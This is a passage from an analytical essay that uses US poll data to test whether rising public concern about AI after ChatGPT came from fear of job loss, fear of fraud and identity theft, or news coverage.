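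Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023) suggests that ChatGPT may have changed how people picture automation, from robots in warehouses to software that can write and code. In Axios' *New office lingo* (2023), Lydia Saad, who directs Gallup's research on American society, says ChatGPT's arrival "seems like the obvious catalyst" for workers' concern.

Company leaders then gave workers much the same message. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A few weeks later Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, wrote to staff that he expected generative AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce. In the memo that made AI use a basic expectation at Shopify, Tobi Lütke also told teams to show why AI could not do the work before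 asking for more staff.

Unlike resentment at imposition, this fear can affect people who took up AI gladly, because the better it does their work, the more reason they have to worry. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, found that Americans who use AI at least several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who use it a few times a month or a year. That fits the argument, but people whose jobs AI does well would probably both use it often and fear it, even if using it didn't change how they felt.

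### Jobs in the country

More Americans expect AI to reduce jobs overall than worry about losing their own to it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 70% of adults thought AI would reduce job opportunities, while 30% of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it.

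Most workers could be right both that AI will reduce the number of jobs and that they will keep their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nine in ten workers would still have theirs.

Three American pollsters have asked about jobs in the country more than once. All three recruit their respondents at random.

| Poll and prediction | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup and Bentley University: AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |
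| McClain and Park, for Pew: AI will lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | – | 64% | – | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI is likely to decrease job opportunities for people | – | – | 56% | 70% |

Quinnipiac's 14-point rise in the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities came between April 2025 and March 2026. In the trend tables published by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share expecting AI to increase job opportunities fell from 13% to 7%, the share expecting little difference fell from 24% to 18%, and slightly fewer people had no answer. So pessimists gained from both groups. The 2026 poll reached 1,397 adults by telephone, and if the earlier one was about as large, the rise is roughly six standard errors.

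The percentages differ partly because the polls offered different answers. Quinnipiac's respondents could say that AI would make little difference. Marist Poll's *AI Use, September 2025* (2025) made people choose whether AI would create more jobs than it eliminates or eliminate more than it creates, and 67% chose the second. Reuters and Ipsos asked about people's concerns rather than their predictions, and Quartz reports that 71% were concerned in August 2025 that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

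Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll found that 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities, a difference well within sampling error. If the fear came mainly from office workers trying the software on their own tasks, they should have been more pessimistic than blue-collar workers. By the time of the poll, though, people who had never used a chatbot had also heard the warnings, which could explain the similar figures.

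### Their own jobs

Gallup has the longest record of personal worry. In August of most years it asks employed Americans whether they are worried about various things "happening to you, personally, in the near future". In 2017 it added a question about their job becoming obsolete because of technology, which it has not asked every year since. Gallup (2023) gives the full results up to that year, and *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports the latest rise, of seven points in a year. Quinnipiac has asked a similar question about AI since May 2023.

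| Year | Gallup: worried that technology will make their job obsolete | Quinnipiac: very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their job obsolete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 13% | – |
| 2018 | 15% | – |
| 2019 | 17% | – |
| 2021 | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 22% | 24% |
| 2025 | 20% | 21% |
| 2026 | 27% | 30% |

In both series, personal worry was higher in 2023 than before ChatGPT, slipped a little by 2025, and then jumped. Gallup interviewed only 491 workers in 2023, with a margin of error of 5 points either way. If its later samples were about the same size, the standard error of the latest change is about 3 points, so Gallup's seven-point rise is only a little more than chance could produce. Quinnipiac's nine-point rise over almost the same period makes Gallup's much more believable.

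The 2023 increase is the best evidence that ChatGPT itself frightened office workers. Gallup attributes it almost entirely to people with college degrees, among whom the share worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete rose from 8% in 2021 to 20%. Among workers without a degree, the share stayed at about 24%. Gallup also asked about five other job worries, including layoffs, lower wages and shorter hours, and none rose by a statistically significant amount. Those worries have followed the economy in the past. Fear of being laid off rose from 15% in August 2008 to 31% in August 2009, during the financial crisis. A general loss of confidence in 2023 would probably have raised several of these worries.

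College graduates were still not the most worried group in 2023, when 32% of workers with no more than a high-school education feared becoming obsolete, as did 36% of those in households earning under $50,000. Each group had fewer than 100 respondents, so the figures are rough. ChatGPT seems to have raised graduates' worry to a level that other workers had felt for years.

Graduates may since have become the more worried group. Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian news report on Gallup's latest poll, puts the worried share at 29% among graduates and 25% among others. The report seems to have swapped the two groups' figures for 2017, so it may have swapped the 2026 figures too. Either way, the share among graduates is at least three times what it was in 2021. The gap between age groups is wider. More than a third of workers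 aged 18 to 44 were worried, up eight points in a year, compared with one in five of those aged 45 and over.

Swiss graduates' acceptance of AI for medical diagnosis barely changed between Baumann and colleagues' two surveys, but it changed more among people with less schooling. If fear for office jobs had driven the Swiss shift, graduates' views should have changed more. However, the surveys asked about AI in decisions such as loans and diagnoses, and a translator who feared for her job might still have accepted AI reading an X-ray.

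### Why one poll finds 27% and another 52%

In MITRE's July 2023 poll, 52% of employed Americans were worried that AI would replace their jobs, a much higher share than in either series. Gallup's figure was 27% in its latest poll, but only 22% in August 2023, which is the closer comparison in time.

Much of the difference between the Gallup and MITRE findings could come from the wording. Gallup asks about the near future and accepts only "worried" or "not worried". A 30-year-old accountant who expects software to take over in 15 years, or who feels slightly uneasy, may well answer "not worried". MITRE describes its finding without a time limit, so the same accountant could count as worried. Gallup also asks about technology in general, while MITRE asks about AI.

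Other polls show how much small changes in the question matter:

- In February 2026, 18% of American workers told Gallup that their job was likely to disappear within five years, up from 15% in 2025, according to LatestLY (2026). SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work* adds that the share was 23% at organisations that had adopted AI. Quinnipiac found 30% concerned a month later, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely, as anyone who buys fire insurance is.
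- About a third of workers expected AI to mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run, as Lin and Parker (2025), in *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*, found for Pew. Someone can expect fewer openings elsewhere and still feel safe in their current post.
- Slides on the website of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, put the share of workers who worry that AI may make "some or all" of their duties obsolete at 38%. Losing some duties is a much milder fate than losing a job.
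- Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026) gives 23% for concern about the coming year. But 28% of the people in that sample did not work, and leaving them out raises the figure to 32%.

Wording probably doesn't explain all of the difference, though. Quinnipiac's May 2023 poll also named AI, set no time limit and counted people who were only somewhat concerned, but its figure was 24%, close to Gallup's and far from MITRE's two months later.

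Differences in sampling may account for much of the rest. Gallup and Quinnipiac called random telephone numbers, while MITRE's online respondents may not be a random sample. People who answer online surveys spend time at a computer and may have jobs that AI threatens more. They may also find it easier to admit a fear on a screen than to an interviewer. The safest estimate for 2023 is that between a fifth and a quarter of American workers feared for their own jobs. MITRE's 52% should not serve as the starting point of a trend.

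### Whether the fear changes attitudes to AI

Someone can expect AI to cut jobs and still like it, and a manager might like it for that reason. The job-loss explanation therefore needs evidence that people's fear of losing their jobs makes them think worse of AI.

Edelman's *Why AI Still Isn't Routine at Work*, based on an October 2025 poll, reports that 70% of Americans, 69% of Britons and 62% of Germans thought business leaders may not be honest with their employees about how many jobs AI would eliminate, and which ones. Anyone who agrees has more or less accepted that AI will eliminate jobs. Edelman also found that only 18% of people who reject the growing use of AI had had a very bad experience with generative AI, against 8% of those who embrace it. Edelman concludes that employees resist AI because of what they fear, not what they have seen. The figures suggest that bad experiences explain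 little of the hostility, but they don't show that the fear is about jobs. It could equally be about fraud or privacy.

People may trust their own employers more than employers in general. In the survey on the National Academies' slides, 64% of workers agreed that their employer was transparent about how technology would affect jobs in their organisation. This resembles the gap between societal and personal worry, in that people expect the harm to happen at other companies. Agreement was highest among upper managers, at 78%, compared with 65% of middle managers, 58% of individual workers and 56% of frontline managers.

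Edelman's most direct evidence is that many employees said generative AI would appeal to them more if they thought their employer wanted it for productivity rather than job cuts. The share was 76% in Brazil, 69% in China, 62% in Britain, 59% in the United States and 53% in Germany. But the question named both purposes, and hardly anyone would prefer the one that might put their job at risk, so the answers don't show how many employees were thinking about job cuts beforehand.

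Workers who avoid AI often give reasons other than fear of losing their jobs. Sanders (2026), reporting for the Associated Press on Gallup's February survey, writes that many of them prefer to work without it, object to it on ethical grounds or worry about data privacy. Some ethical objections might involve fear for jobs, for instance among people who think it wrong to replace colleagues with software, but the survey answers don't separate these from other ethical objections.

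Experiments can test the effects of this fear better than surveys can, because a researcher can give alarming information to a random half of the participants and compare them with the rest. *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), by the American political scientist Baobao Zhang, reports three such experiments. Zhang told American workers how automation had already affected jobs and what experts expected next. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

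In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023), Philipp Lergetporer, Katharina Wedel and Katharina Werner told a random group of Germans how much of their own occupation machines could do. Most people had underestimated the risk, especially those in the most automatable occupations. Those who got the information became more concerned about their professional future and more willing to take further training. In the most automatable occupations, willingness to train rose by about five percentage points.

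These experiments support the claim that people worry more about work when they learn that a machine can do their job, and ChatGPT gave millions of people that information in a vivid form. Whether they then think worse of AI remains untested, because Zhang measured opinions about policy, and Lergetporer and colleagues measured expectations and training. Their German participants also responded by wanting to learn something, and a frightened worker might likewise respond to ChatGPT by becoming a keen user of it. Telling people how exposed their jobs are to generative AI, and then asking them Pew's question about concern and excitement, would be a cheap experiment and more informative than another poll.

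### What has happened to jobs

Far fewer Americans have lost their jobs to AI so far than the polls might suggest. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), though hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly three in every thousand of the approximately 1.7 million layoffs and discharges that American employers have typically made each month in recent years.

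Workers give a similar account. *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the reason. Common explanations included restructuring and the elimination of their role. HR Dive notes Gallup's caveat that AI may have influenced some of those decisions without the workers being told. Companies' own statements could overstate or understate AI's role, since a firm that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it efficient, while a firm that replaced people with AI may prefer to say nothing.

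Counting layoffs also misses the people whom companies never hire. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment by age in occupations ranked by how much of the work generative AI can do. After allowing for changes that affected whole firms, it found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to the least exposed. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, similarly found that the number of junior staff at companies that adopted generative AI fell relative to other companies, mainly because the adopters hired fewer of them.

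Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much smaller effects in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. Using AI chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The American and Danish results can both be right, since a drop in hiring beginners would barely change the average for a whole occupation. But the American drop also began around the time interest rates rose and technology companies stopped expanding, and researchers still disagree about how much of it AI caused.

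If AI is closing off entry-level jobs, young people have good reason to be more worried than the unemployment rate suggests. By 2025 they had also become pessimistic about the job market in general. WOGX's *Young Americans stand out for job market pessimism, data shows* reports that Gallup found the share of young Americans who thought it was a good time to find a job fell to 55% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Other evidence also suggests that the job market is weakening. HR Dive reports that 21% of American workers said in early 2026 that their employer was cutting staff, a share that had nearly tripled between mid-2022 and late 2025. CBS News found that four times as many Americans thought their area had fewer good jobs than five years earlier as thought it had more.

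In 2023 workers' other job worries were stable, so a weak labour market can't easily explain why fear of technology rose. By 2026 people had several reasons to feel insecure, and some may have blamed AI for a shortage of jobs that had other causes. Brown and Rothschild (2026), in *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, suggest instead that fears about AI may already be shaking Americans' confidence, before AI has taken many jobs. Either explanation could account for the 2026 figures.

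### An old expectation and a new worry

Americans expected AI to destroy jobs long before ChatGPT, which is a serious problem for this explanation. *Optimism and Anxiety* (2018), a report by Gallup and Northeastern University, found that 73% of American adults thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. In 2023, several months after ChatGPT's release, 75% told Gallup and Bentley University that AI would reduce the number of jobs. The questions were not identical, but the figures don't suggest that ChatGPT created this expectation. The figure was 75% again in 2024 and 73% in 2025, while the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025.

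Personal worry rose around the time ChatGPT came out, but not enough to explain the 14-point jump in Pew's measure of concern. Gallup's figure rose by seven points among workers between August 2021 and August 2023. In Quinnipiac's May 2023 poll, 64% of adults had a job, so the newly worried workers were only about 4.5% of all adults (0.07 × 0.64). Even if every one of them became more concerned than excited about AI for that reason, they would account for about a third of Pew's jump. The true number could be higher if many workers started to worry while others stopped, but most of the jump must still have come from people who were not newly afraid for their own jobs.

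The percentage of people who say AI will eliminate jobs can stay steady while what they mean by that answer changes. In 2018, someone might have agreed but expected the losses to happen later and to other people. After trying ChatGPT, the same person might give the same answer and be seriously worried. None of these polls recorded how strongly people held the belief or how soon they expected the losses, so this reply is plausible but hard to test.

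In 2026, the expectation that AI will reduce jobs across society rose in all three poll series that measure it, and people's fear for their own jobs rose in both series that measure that. The increase in Gallup and Bentley's poll was sharpest among people aged 18 to 29. The share of them expecting AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Even if each year's sample had only 300 people of that age, the 13-point rise would be more than three standard errors. Among people aged 45 to 59, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 75% to 84%. Young adults had been more optimistic than others about AI and work, but they are now about as pessimistic. In Quinnipiac's poll they were the most pessimistic generation, with 81% expecting fewer job opportunities.

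Pew's figures allow a rough test of whether this affected people's general view of AI, because McClain and Park give both answers by age.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
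| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

The more an age group came to expect job losses, the more its concern about AI grew. Both rose most among adults under 30, followed by those aged 30 to 49, those aged 65 and over, and those aged 50 to 64. Four groups would fall into the same order on both measures by chance about one time in 24. This suggests that expecting job losses made people more concerned, though something else about being young in these years, such as using AI at school, might have changed both answers.

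The same figures also limit how much fear of job loss can explain. Across all adults, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points, while the share more concerned than excited rose by one. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share more concerned than excited fell by nine points, although slightly more of them expected AI to cut jobs. In 2026, 72% of that age group expected fewer jobs and 47% were more concerned than excited, so at least a quarter of the group expected job losses without being more concerned than excited. Many people in this group will retire before the end of the 20 years that Pew asked about.

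## The view that people fear identity theft and fraud

Scammers can use AI to defraud people who don't use it themselves. In June 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee about a phone call in which she heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing, before a man came on the line and demanded a ransom. Her daughter was safe, and DeStefano believed the caller had used AI to clone the girl's voice.

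Fear of fraud can affect people whom the other two explanations leave out. Retired people have no job to lose, and customers who dislike Copilot can sometimes switch to a plan without it, but nobody can opt out of being called by a scammer with a convincing fake voice. Most of the Americans who became more concerned than excited about AI in 2023 were not newly afraid for their own jobs, which makes an explanation that applies to everyone with a phone and a bank account attractive. It might also explain why concern rose among people who had heard only a little about AI, since one story about a cloned voice could frighten someone who knows nothing else about it.

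When MITRE announced a nine-point fall in the share of Americans who think AI is safe, Douglas Robbins, a MITRE vice president, said the fall was not surprising. He mentioned AI's potential effect on jobs and "the news around nefarious hacks like deepfake photos and videos". A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording, made with AI, of something that never happened. Robbins offered no evidence that deepfakes had changed anyone's mind, and he blamed news about them rather than people's experience of being cheated by one.

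### Three fears that surveys mix

Identity theft is the use of someone's personal details to get money, credit or services in their name. Victims may have done nothing careless and only find out when a lender writes to them about a loan they never took out. Criminals often get the details by hacking a company that holds them, or by buying them from someone who has done so.

In impersonation fraud, criminals deceive victims directly by posing as someone they trust, such as an employee of their bank or a grandson who needs bail. Victims usually send the money themselves, which can make it harder to get back.

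People also worry about what happens to the information they type into AI services, such as medical symptoms or an employer's contracts. Even if no criminal is involved, the company may store the conversation, train its next model on it, or leak it by mistake. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI said it might also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. In a King's College London survey, privacy was the most common reason British adults gave for limiting their use of AI.

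Organisations that count these crimes define them differently. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) defines a scam as being deceived into losing money, and excludes identity theft unless the criminal tricked the victim in person. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll that counted lost money and lost personal information together, and found that about three in ten Americans had lost one or the other.

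Scams can also lead to identity theft. In 44% of the scams that people described to Gallup, the victim gave the scammer account details or personal identification. So when a pollster asks about "identity theft", some respondents are probably thinking of a scam such as a fake call from the bank.

### What AI changes for criminals

In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained why so many fraudulent emails are absurd. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing. Much of a scam's cost comes later, because the scammer has to correspond with everyone who replies, and many of them drop out before they pay. An absurd email saves the scammer work because only the most gullible people answer it.

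With generative AI, the correspondence also takes little labour, because software can hold fluent conversations with thousands of people at once. On Herley's reasoning, scammers then have less need to put sceptical people off and can send everyone something plausible. People who used to laugh at scam emails would have a new reason to worry.

Experiments suggest that AI fakes are good enough to fool people. For a 2024 study, Fredrik Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent 101 volunteers phishing emails, which try to lure people into clicking a harmful link. Of those who got personalised emails, 54% clicked, whether AI had researched and written the email on its own or human experts had written it. Only 12% clicked on a generic email. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners took a cloned voice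 and a recording of the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call on which fraudsters had faked the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues.

AI probably changes identity theft less. Chatbots don't supply people's Social Security numbers, and hackers could already get millions of records at once by breaking into a large company's database. AI mostly helps in smaller ways, such as faking a document or a face for an online identity check, or persuading victims to reveal details that a thief still lacks. The *2025 Trends in Identity Report* (2025) from the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit that helps victims, describes criminals who use what they already know about someone to pass for a legitimate company and get the rest.

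When people type data into AI services, the main change is how much they disclose. Chatbots encourage people to explain their problems at length, so they collect details that few would have typed into a search engine. The risk grows with use, and people who avoid chatbots mostly escape it, unless a doctor or an employer enters their details. If this risk were the main cause of worry about AI, regular users should be the most worried.

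### Polls about AI and crime

In July 2023, MITRE found that 80% of American adults worried about criminals using AI for cyberattacks, 78% about its use for identity theft and 74% about deceptive political advertisements. Far fewer workers worried about AI replacing their jobs. Scams also come near the top when pollsters ask people to rank their worries about AI.

MITRE published no November 2022 figures to compare these with. The closest earlier item is concern about malicious use of AI, which had fallen slightly by then. The questions differ, and respondents asked about "malicious use" could think of armed drones as easily as stolen bank details. Still, nearly four in five Americans already worried about people doing harm with AI before ChatGPT came out, so its release probably did not create that worry.

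The 78% also looks too high to be the share of people who feared for themselves. Three months later, 72% of Americans told Gallup that they worried at least occasionally about being a victim of identity theft of any kind. AI-assisted identity theft is only one kind, so fewer people should fear it. MITRE's respondents were probably thinking partly of harm to other people, since the published wording does not specify whose identity a criminal would steal. Some may also have agreed with a worry they would not have raised themselves. Using an online sample could have raised the figure by a few points too.

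Neither problem shows that the fear isn't real. But MITRE's figures measure widespread societal worry at one date, so they can't show that it grew, which the fraud explanation requires.

### Worry about identity theft since 2009

Gallup has a much longer record, having asked about identity theft since 2009. In October of most years, it asks roughly 1,000 randomly recruited American adults how often "you, yourself" worry about various crimes. The percentages up to 2023 come from Gallup's trend table, and the last one comes from Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025).

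| October of | Frequently | Occasionally | Frequently or occasionally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 31% | 35% | 66% |
| 2010 | 29% | 41% | 70% |
| 2011 | 34% | 33% | 67% |
| 2013 | 31% | 39% | 70% |
| 2015 | 36% | 33% | 69% |
| 2016 | 33% | 37% | 70% |
| 2017 | 32% | 34% | 66% |
| 2018 | 32% | 35% | 67% |
| 2019 | 35% | 32% | 67% |
| 2020 | 27% | 39% | 66% |
| 2021 | 35% | 37% | 72% |
| 2022 | 37% | 36% | 73% |
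| 2023 | 39% | 33% | 72% |
| 2025 | – | – | 69% |

Gallup finished interviewing for its 2022 poll about six weeks before ChatGPT's release, and carried out its 2023 poll after Pew had recorded the 14-point jump in concern about AI. Worry about identity theft went from 73% to 72% between the two polls. With about 1,000 people in each sample, the standard error of the difference is 2 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of five points and a rise of three.

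Worry rose by about five points between 2019 and 2021, but generative AI was barely known then. Worry has since fallen, and the 2025 figure of 69% is one point above the 68% average for the nine polls from 2009 to 2019.

Gallup published its 2026 crime poll in November. *Crime*, Gallup's index page for its crime research, still lists identity theft and scams as Americans' top crime worries but gives no percentages. The crime analyst Asher (2026) reports in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* that 46% of Americans in the same poll thought crime had risen nationally, the lowest share since 2001. A survey by the Council on Criminal Justice, an American research organisation, found that 77% of people worried at least slightly about identity theft, more than about any of the other 26 offences on its list. This higher figure does not show that worry rose, because it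 includes people who were only slightly worried.

Roughly two thirds of Americans worried about identity theft or hacking in 2009, 2014 and 2017, though the worry was linked to something different each time. Gallup's *Two in Three Americans Worry About Identity Theft* (2009) suggested that lawmakers and companies selling identity protection had drawn attention to the crime. In 2014, TIME reported that Americans' most common crime worry in a Gallup poll, at 69%, was hackers stealing the card details they used in shops. In 2017, Gallup thought that breaches at the credit agency Equifax and other companies might be responsible for the worry, according to eSecurity Planet's *Two Thirds of Americans Worry About Hackers, Identity Theft*.

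AI may be the latest thing people associate with this fear. Someone who has worried about identity theft since 2009 will readily agree in 2023 that AI could be used for it, and may mention identity theft first when a pollster asks what is wrong with AI. The old fear then explains what worries them about AI, but not why so many more Americans became worried about AI in the first half of 2023, because fear of identity theft had hardly changed.

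### Whether the fear changed in other ways

The fraud explanation could still be right even though Gallup's line is flat. Suppose that seven in ten Americans already feared identity theft, and many of them learned in the spring of 2023 that AI could help the thieves. They would worry about the crime no more often than before, so Gallup's line would stay flat. But they would have a new reason to worry about AI, so Pew's line would rise.

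The best defense of the view that fraud drove the change is that people's fear of identity theft was constant and only their knowledge of AI's part in it was new. Gallup's series can't refute this, but MITRE's earlier polls count against it, because most Americans already connected AI with malicious use in 2021. The defense also changes the explanation, because it means that new information changed people's opinions. Most people probably got that information from the news.

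A fear can also become more severe without becoming more frequent. In 2009 Gallup noted that most victims of identity theft could quickly undo the damage by cancelling their credit cards. People who expected that nuisance in 2009 might now expect to lose their savings to a scammer imitating a voice they trust, and give Gallup the same answer both times. The series' closest measure of intensity is the share who worry "frequently", which reached its highest level, 39%, in 2023. But it was 37% just before ChatGPT's release, and a two-point rise could easily be due to chance. Most of the increase came between 2020 and 2021, when the share rose from 27% to 35%.

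In Gallup's 2026 scam survey, 77% of adults said the financial consequences of a scam were very harmful, and 66% called scams a major threat to people in the United States. Gallup has no earlier results to compare these with.

Gallup found that fear of specific crimes was generally at or near record levels in 2023, so the 72% figure for identity theft reflected a wider fear of crime. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Americans who worried about having their car stolen or broken into fell from 50% to 39%, and the share who worried about burglary fell from 44% to 34%. Worry about identity theft fell by only three points, which could mean that AI was keeping it high.

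Pre-pandemic figures suggest otherwise. In 2019, 41% worried about car theft and 67% about identity theft, and by 2025 both figures were within two points of those levels. Worry about identity theft fell less because it had risen less. If AI is keeping that worry high, the effect is too small to detect in samples of 1,000.

Age differences in concern about AI don't fit the fraud explanation well either. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 80% of Americans aged 60 and over called scams a major threat, compared with 51% of those under 40. Older people were also more concerned about AI in 2024, as the fraud explanation would predict, but concern has since risen most among adults under 30, the group least likely to call scams a major threat.

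Differences by education give the explanation a little more support. Gallup's *Scams* (2023) reports that 42% of Americans with no college education worried frequently about being scammed, compared with 24% of college graduates. This matches the Swiss surveys, in which acceptance of AI for diagnosis fell further among less educated people than among graduates. But the Swiss question was about diagnosis, not scams, and people with less education may distrust unfamiliar technology for many other reasons.

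### Victims and losses

Crime figures are a poor guide to how much AI has contributed, but they do show whether people had more to fear. The number of identity theft victims seems to have been fairly stable from 2015 to 2023. The share of Americans who said their household had suffered it in the past year was 10% in 2009. Gallup's *U.S. Crime Index Steady, But ID Theft Rises* (2015) put it at 16%, then the highest on record. It was 16% again in 2018, according to UPI (2018), and in 2023, according to Gallup. Identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fell from about 1.4 million in 2021 to about 1.1 million in 2022 and 1.0 million in 2023. The peak came during the pandemic, when criminals claimed unemployment benefits in other people's names. Identity theft was becoming less common, or at least people were reporting it less, in the year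 when concern about AI jumped.

Reported losses have risen even as the number of reports has fallen. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 880,000 complaints in 2023 and 860,000 in 2024, while reported losses rose from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion. Fewer people reported identity crimes to the Identity Theft Resource Center between April 2024 and March 2025, but those who did had lost more.

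The centre says that nobody agrees on the reason, and offers three possible explanations. Criminals may be using AI to choose victims more precisely, so that they attack fewer people and take more from each. Victims may be too worn down by constant breaches to report them. Or people and companies may have become better at protecting themselves. But elsewhere in the report, the centre says that AI lets scammers operate on a much larger scale, which ought to produce more victims. Some criminals could be choosing victims more precisely while others attack more people, but the centre's data can't show how often either happens.

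Its figure of 148% growth in impersonation scams in a year is easy to misread, because it measures growth in their share of all scam reports, which rose from 14% to 34%. Much of that rise came from a fall in Google Voice scams, from 54% of reports to 9%. In these scams, a criminal tricks someone into passing on a verification code and uses it to set up a phone number linked to the victim's. With Google Voice scams left out of both years, impersonation rose from about 30% of the remaining reports to about 37%.

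The cases that frighten people most were also rare among the reports. Only 2% of the impersonation scams, and fewer than 1% of all reported scams, involved somebody posing as a friend or relative. Half of the impersonation scams involved a fake business, and many of those began with a forged email or a false customer service number in search results. Victims of voice cloning may report it only to the police or to nobody, so the true share could be higher, but DeStefano's experience was not typical.

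Gallup's 2026 survey gives the best estimate of how many people scammers cheat, because it didn't depend on victims reporting to an authority. Gallup asked 5,173 randomly recruited adults about 2025, and 6% said a scammer had personally cheated them out of money. That would be about 15.1 million people, with losses of at least $68 billion, more than four times the $16 billion people reported to the FTC.

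The estimated number of victims is more reliable than the estimated total loss. About 310 people in the sample had been scammed, and their median loss was $500. The mean was $5,578 because a few victims lost tens of thousands. A handful more or fewer such victims in the sample could have moved the national total by billions.

Scams may have become less common since ChatGPT's first year. In October 2023, 8% of Americans told Gallup that a scammer had tricked them in the past year, and 15% said it had happened to them or someone in their household. For 2025 the figures were 6% and 10%. The fall in the household figure is too large to be due to chance alone, but Gallup used different surveys and slightly different questions, so it is weak evidence that scams declined and better evidence that they did not surge.

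Of the scams that people described to Gallup in 2026, 12% involved AI or a deepfake as far as they knew. Since 10% of adults lived in a household that had been scammed that year, about 1.2% of adults (0.10 × 0.12) knew of an AI scam in their own home. Gallup warns that victims may not notice AI, but a scam can hardly make people more worried about AI if they never noticed its use, so 1.2% is the relevant figure here. The share was probably even lower in 2023.

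Attempted scams are much more common than successful ones and could do more to keep people anxious. Thomson-DeVeaux reports that in AP-NORC's February 2026 poll, 58% of Americans said they got suspected scam messages, calls or advertisements every day, as did about seven in ten people aged 60 and over. Gallup's figure for 2025 was 41%. According to Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), about nine in ten Americans had encountered a cyberattack or digital scam attempt, and 17% had lost money to one. People who get scam messages may well suspect AI of writing them, whether it did or not.

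However, Americans' fear of being scammed has not risen with their losses. Fraud losses reported to the FTC rose from about $8.8 billion in 2022 to $16 billion in 2025. The share of Americans who worried about being tricked by a scammer went from 57% in 2023, when Gallup first asked, to 53% in 2025. The drop may be due to chance, but a large rise would have shown up in the polls.

Attacks on companies rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and AI may have played a part in many of them. Thieves can use the stolen records for years, so these breaches could eventually produce many new victims of identity theft. The breaches came too late to affect the surveys that recorded the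 rise in worry about AI. If breaches do turn people against AI, opinion of AI in Japan should worsen in 2027.

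## The view that news coverage and politics raised the worry

American concern about AI had jumped by August 2023, when few people had lost a job or money to it. On this view, people worried without such losses because ChatGPT's release had made AI a daily news subject, and they took their opinion of it from headlines, experts' warnings and, later, the leaders of their political party.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter calling on developers to stop training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. News organisations around the world reported both before Pew began its survey at the end of July.

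In a later survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), most Americans said they were getting information about AI. Their main sources included social media, traditional news and science communicators. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, so its findings on public support for such limits may be biased, but it has less reason to distort its findings on where people get their information.

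### How a risk becomes a public fear

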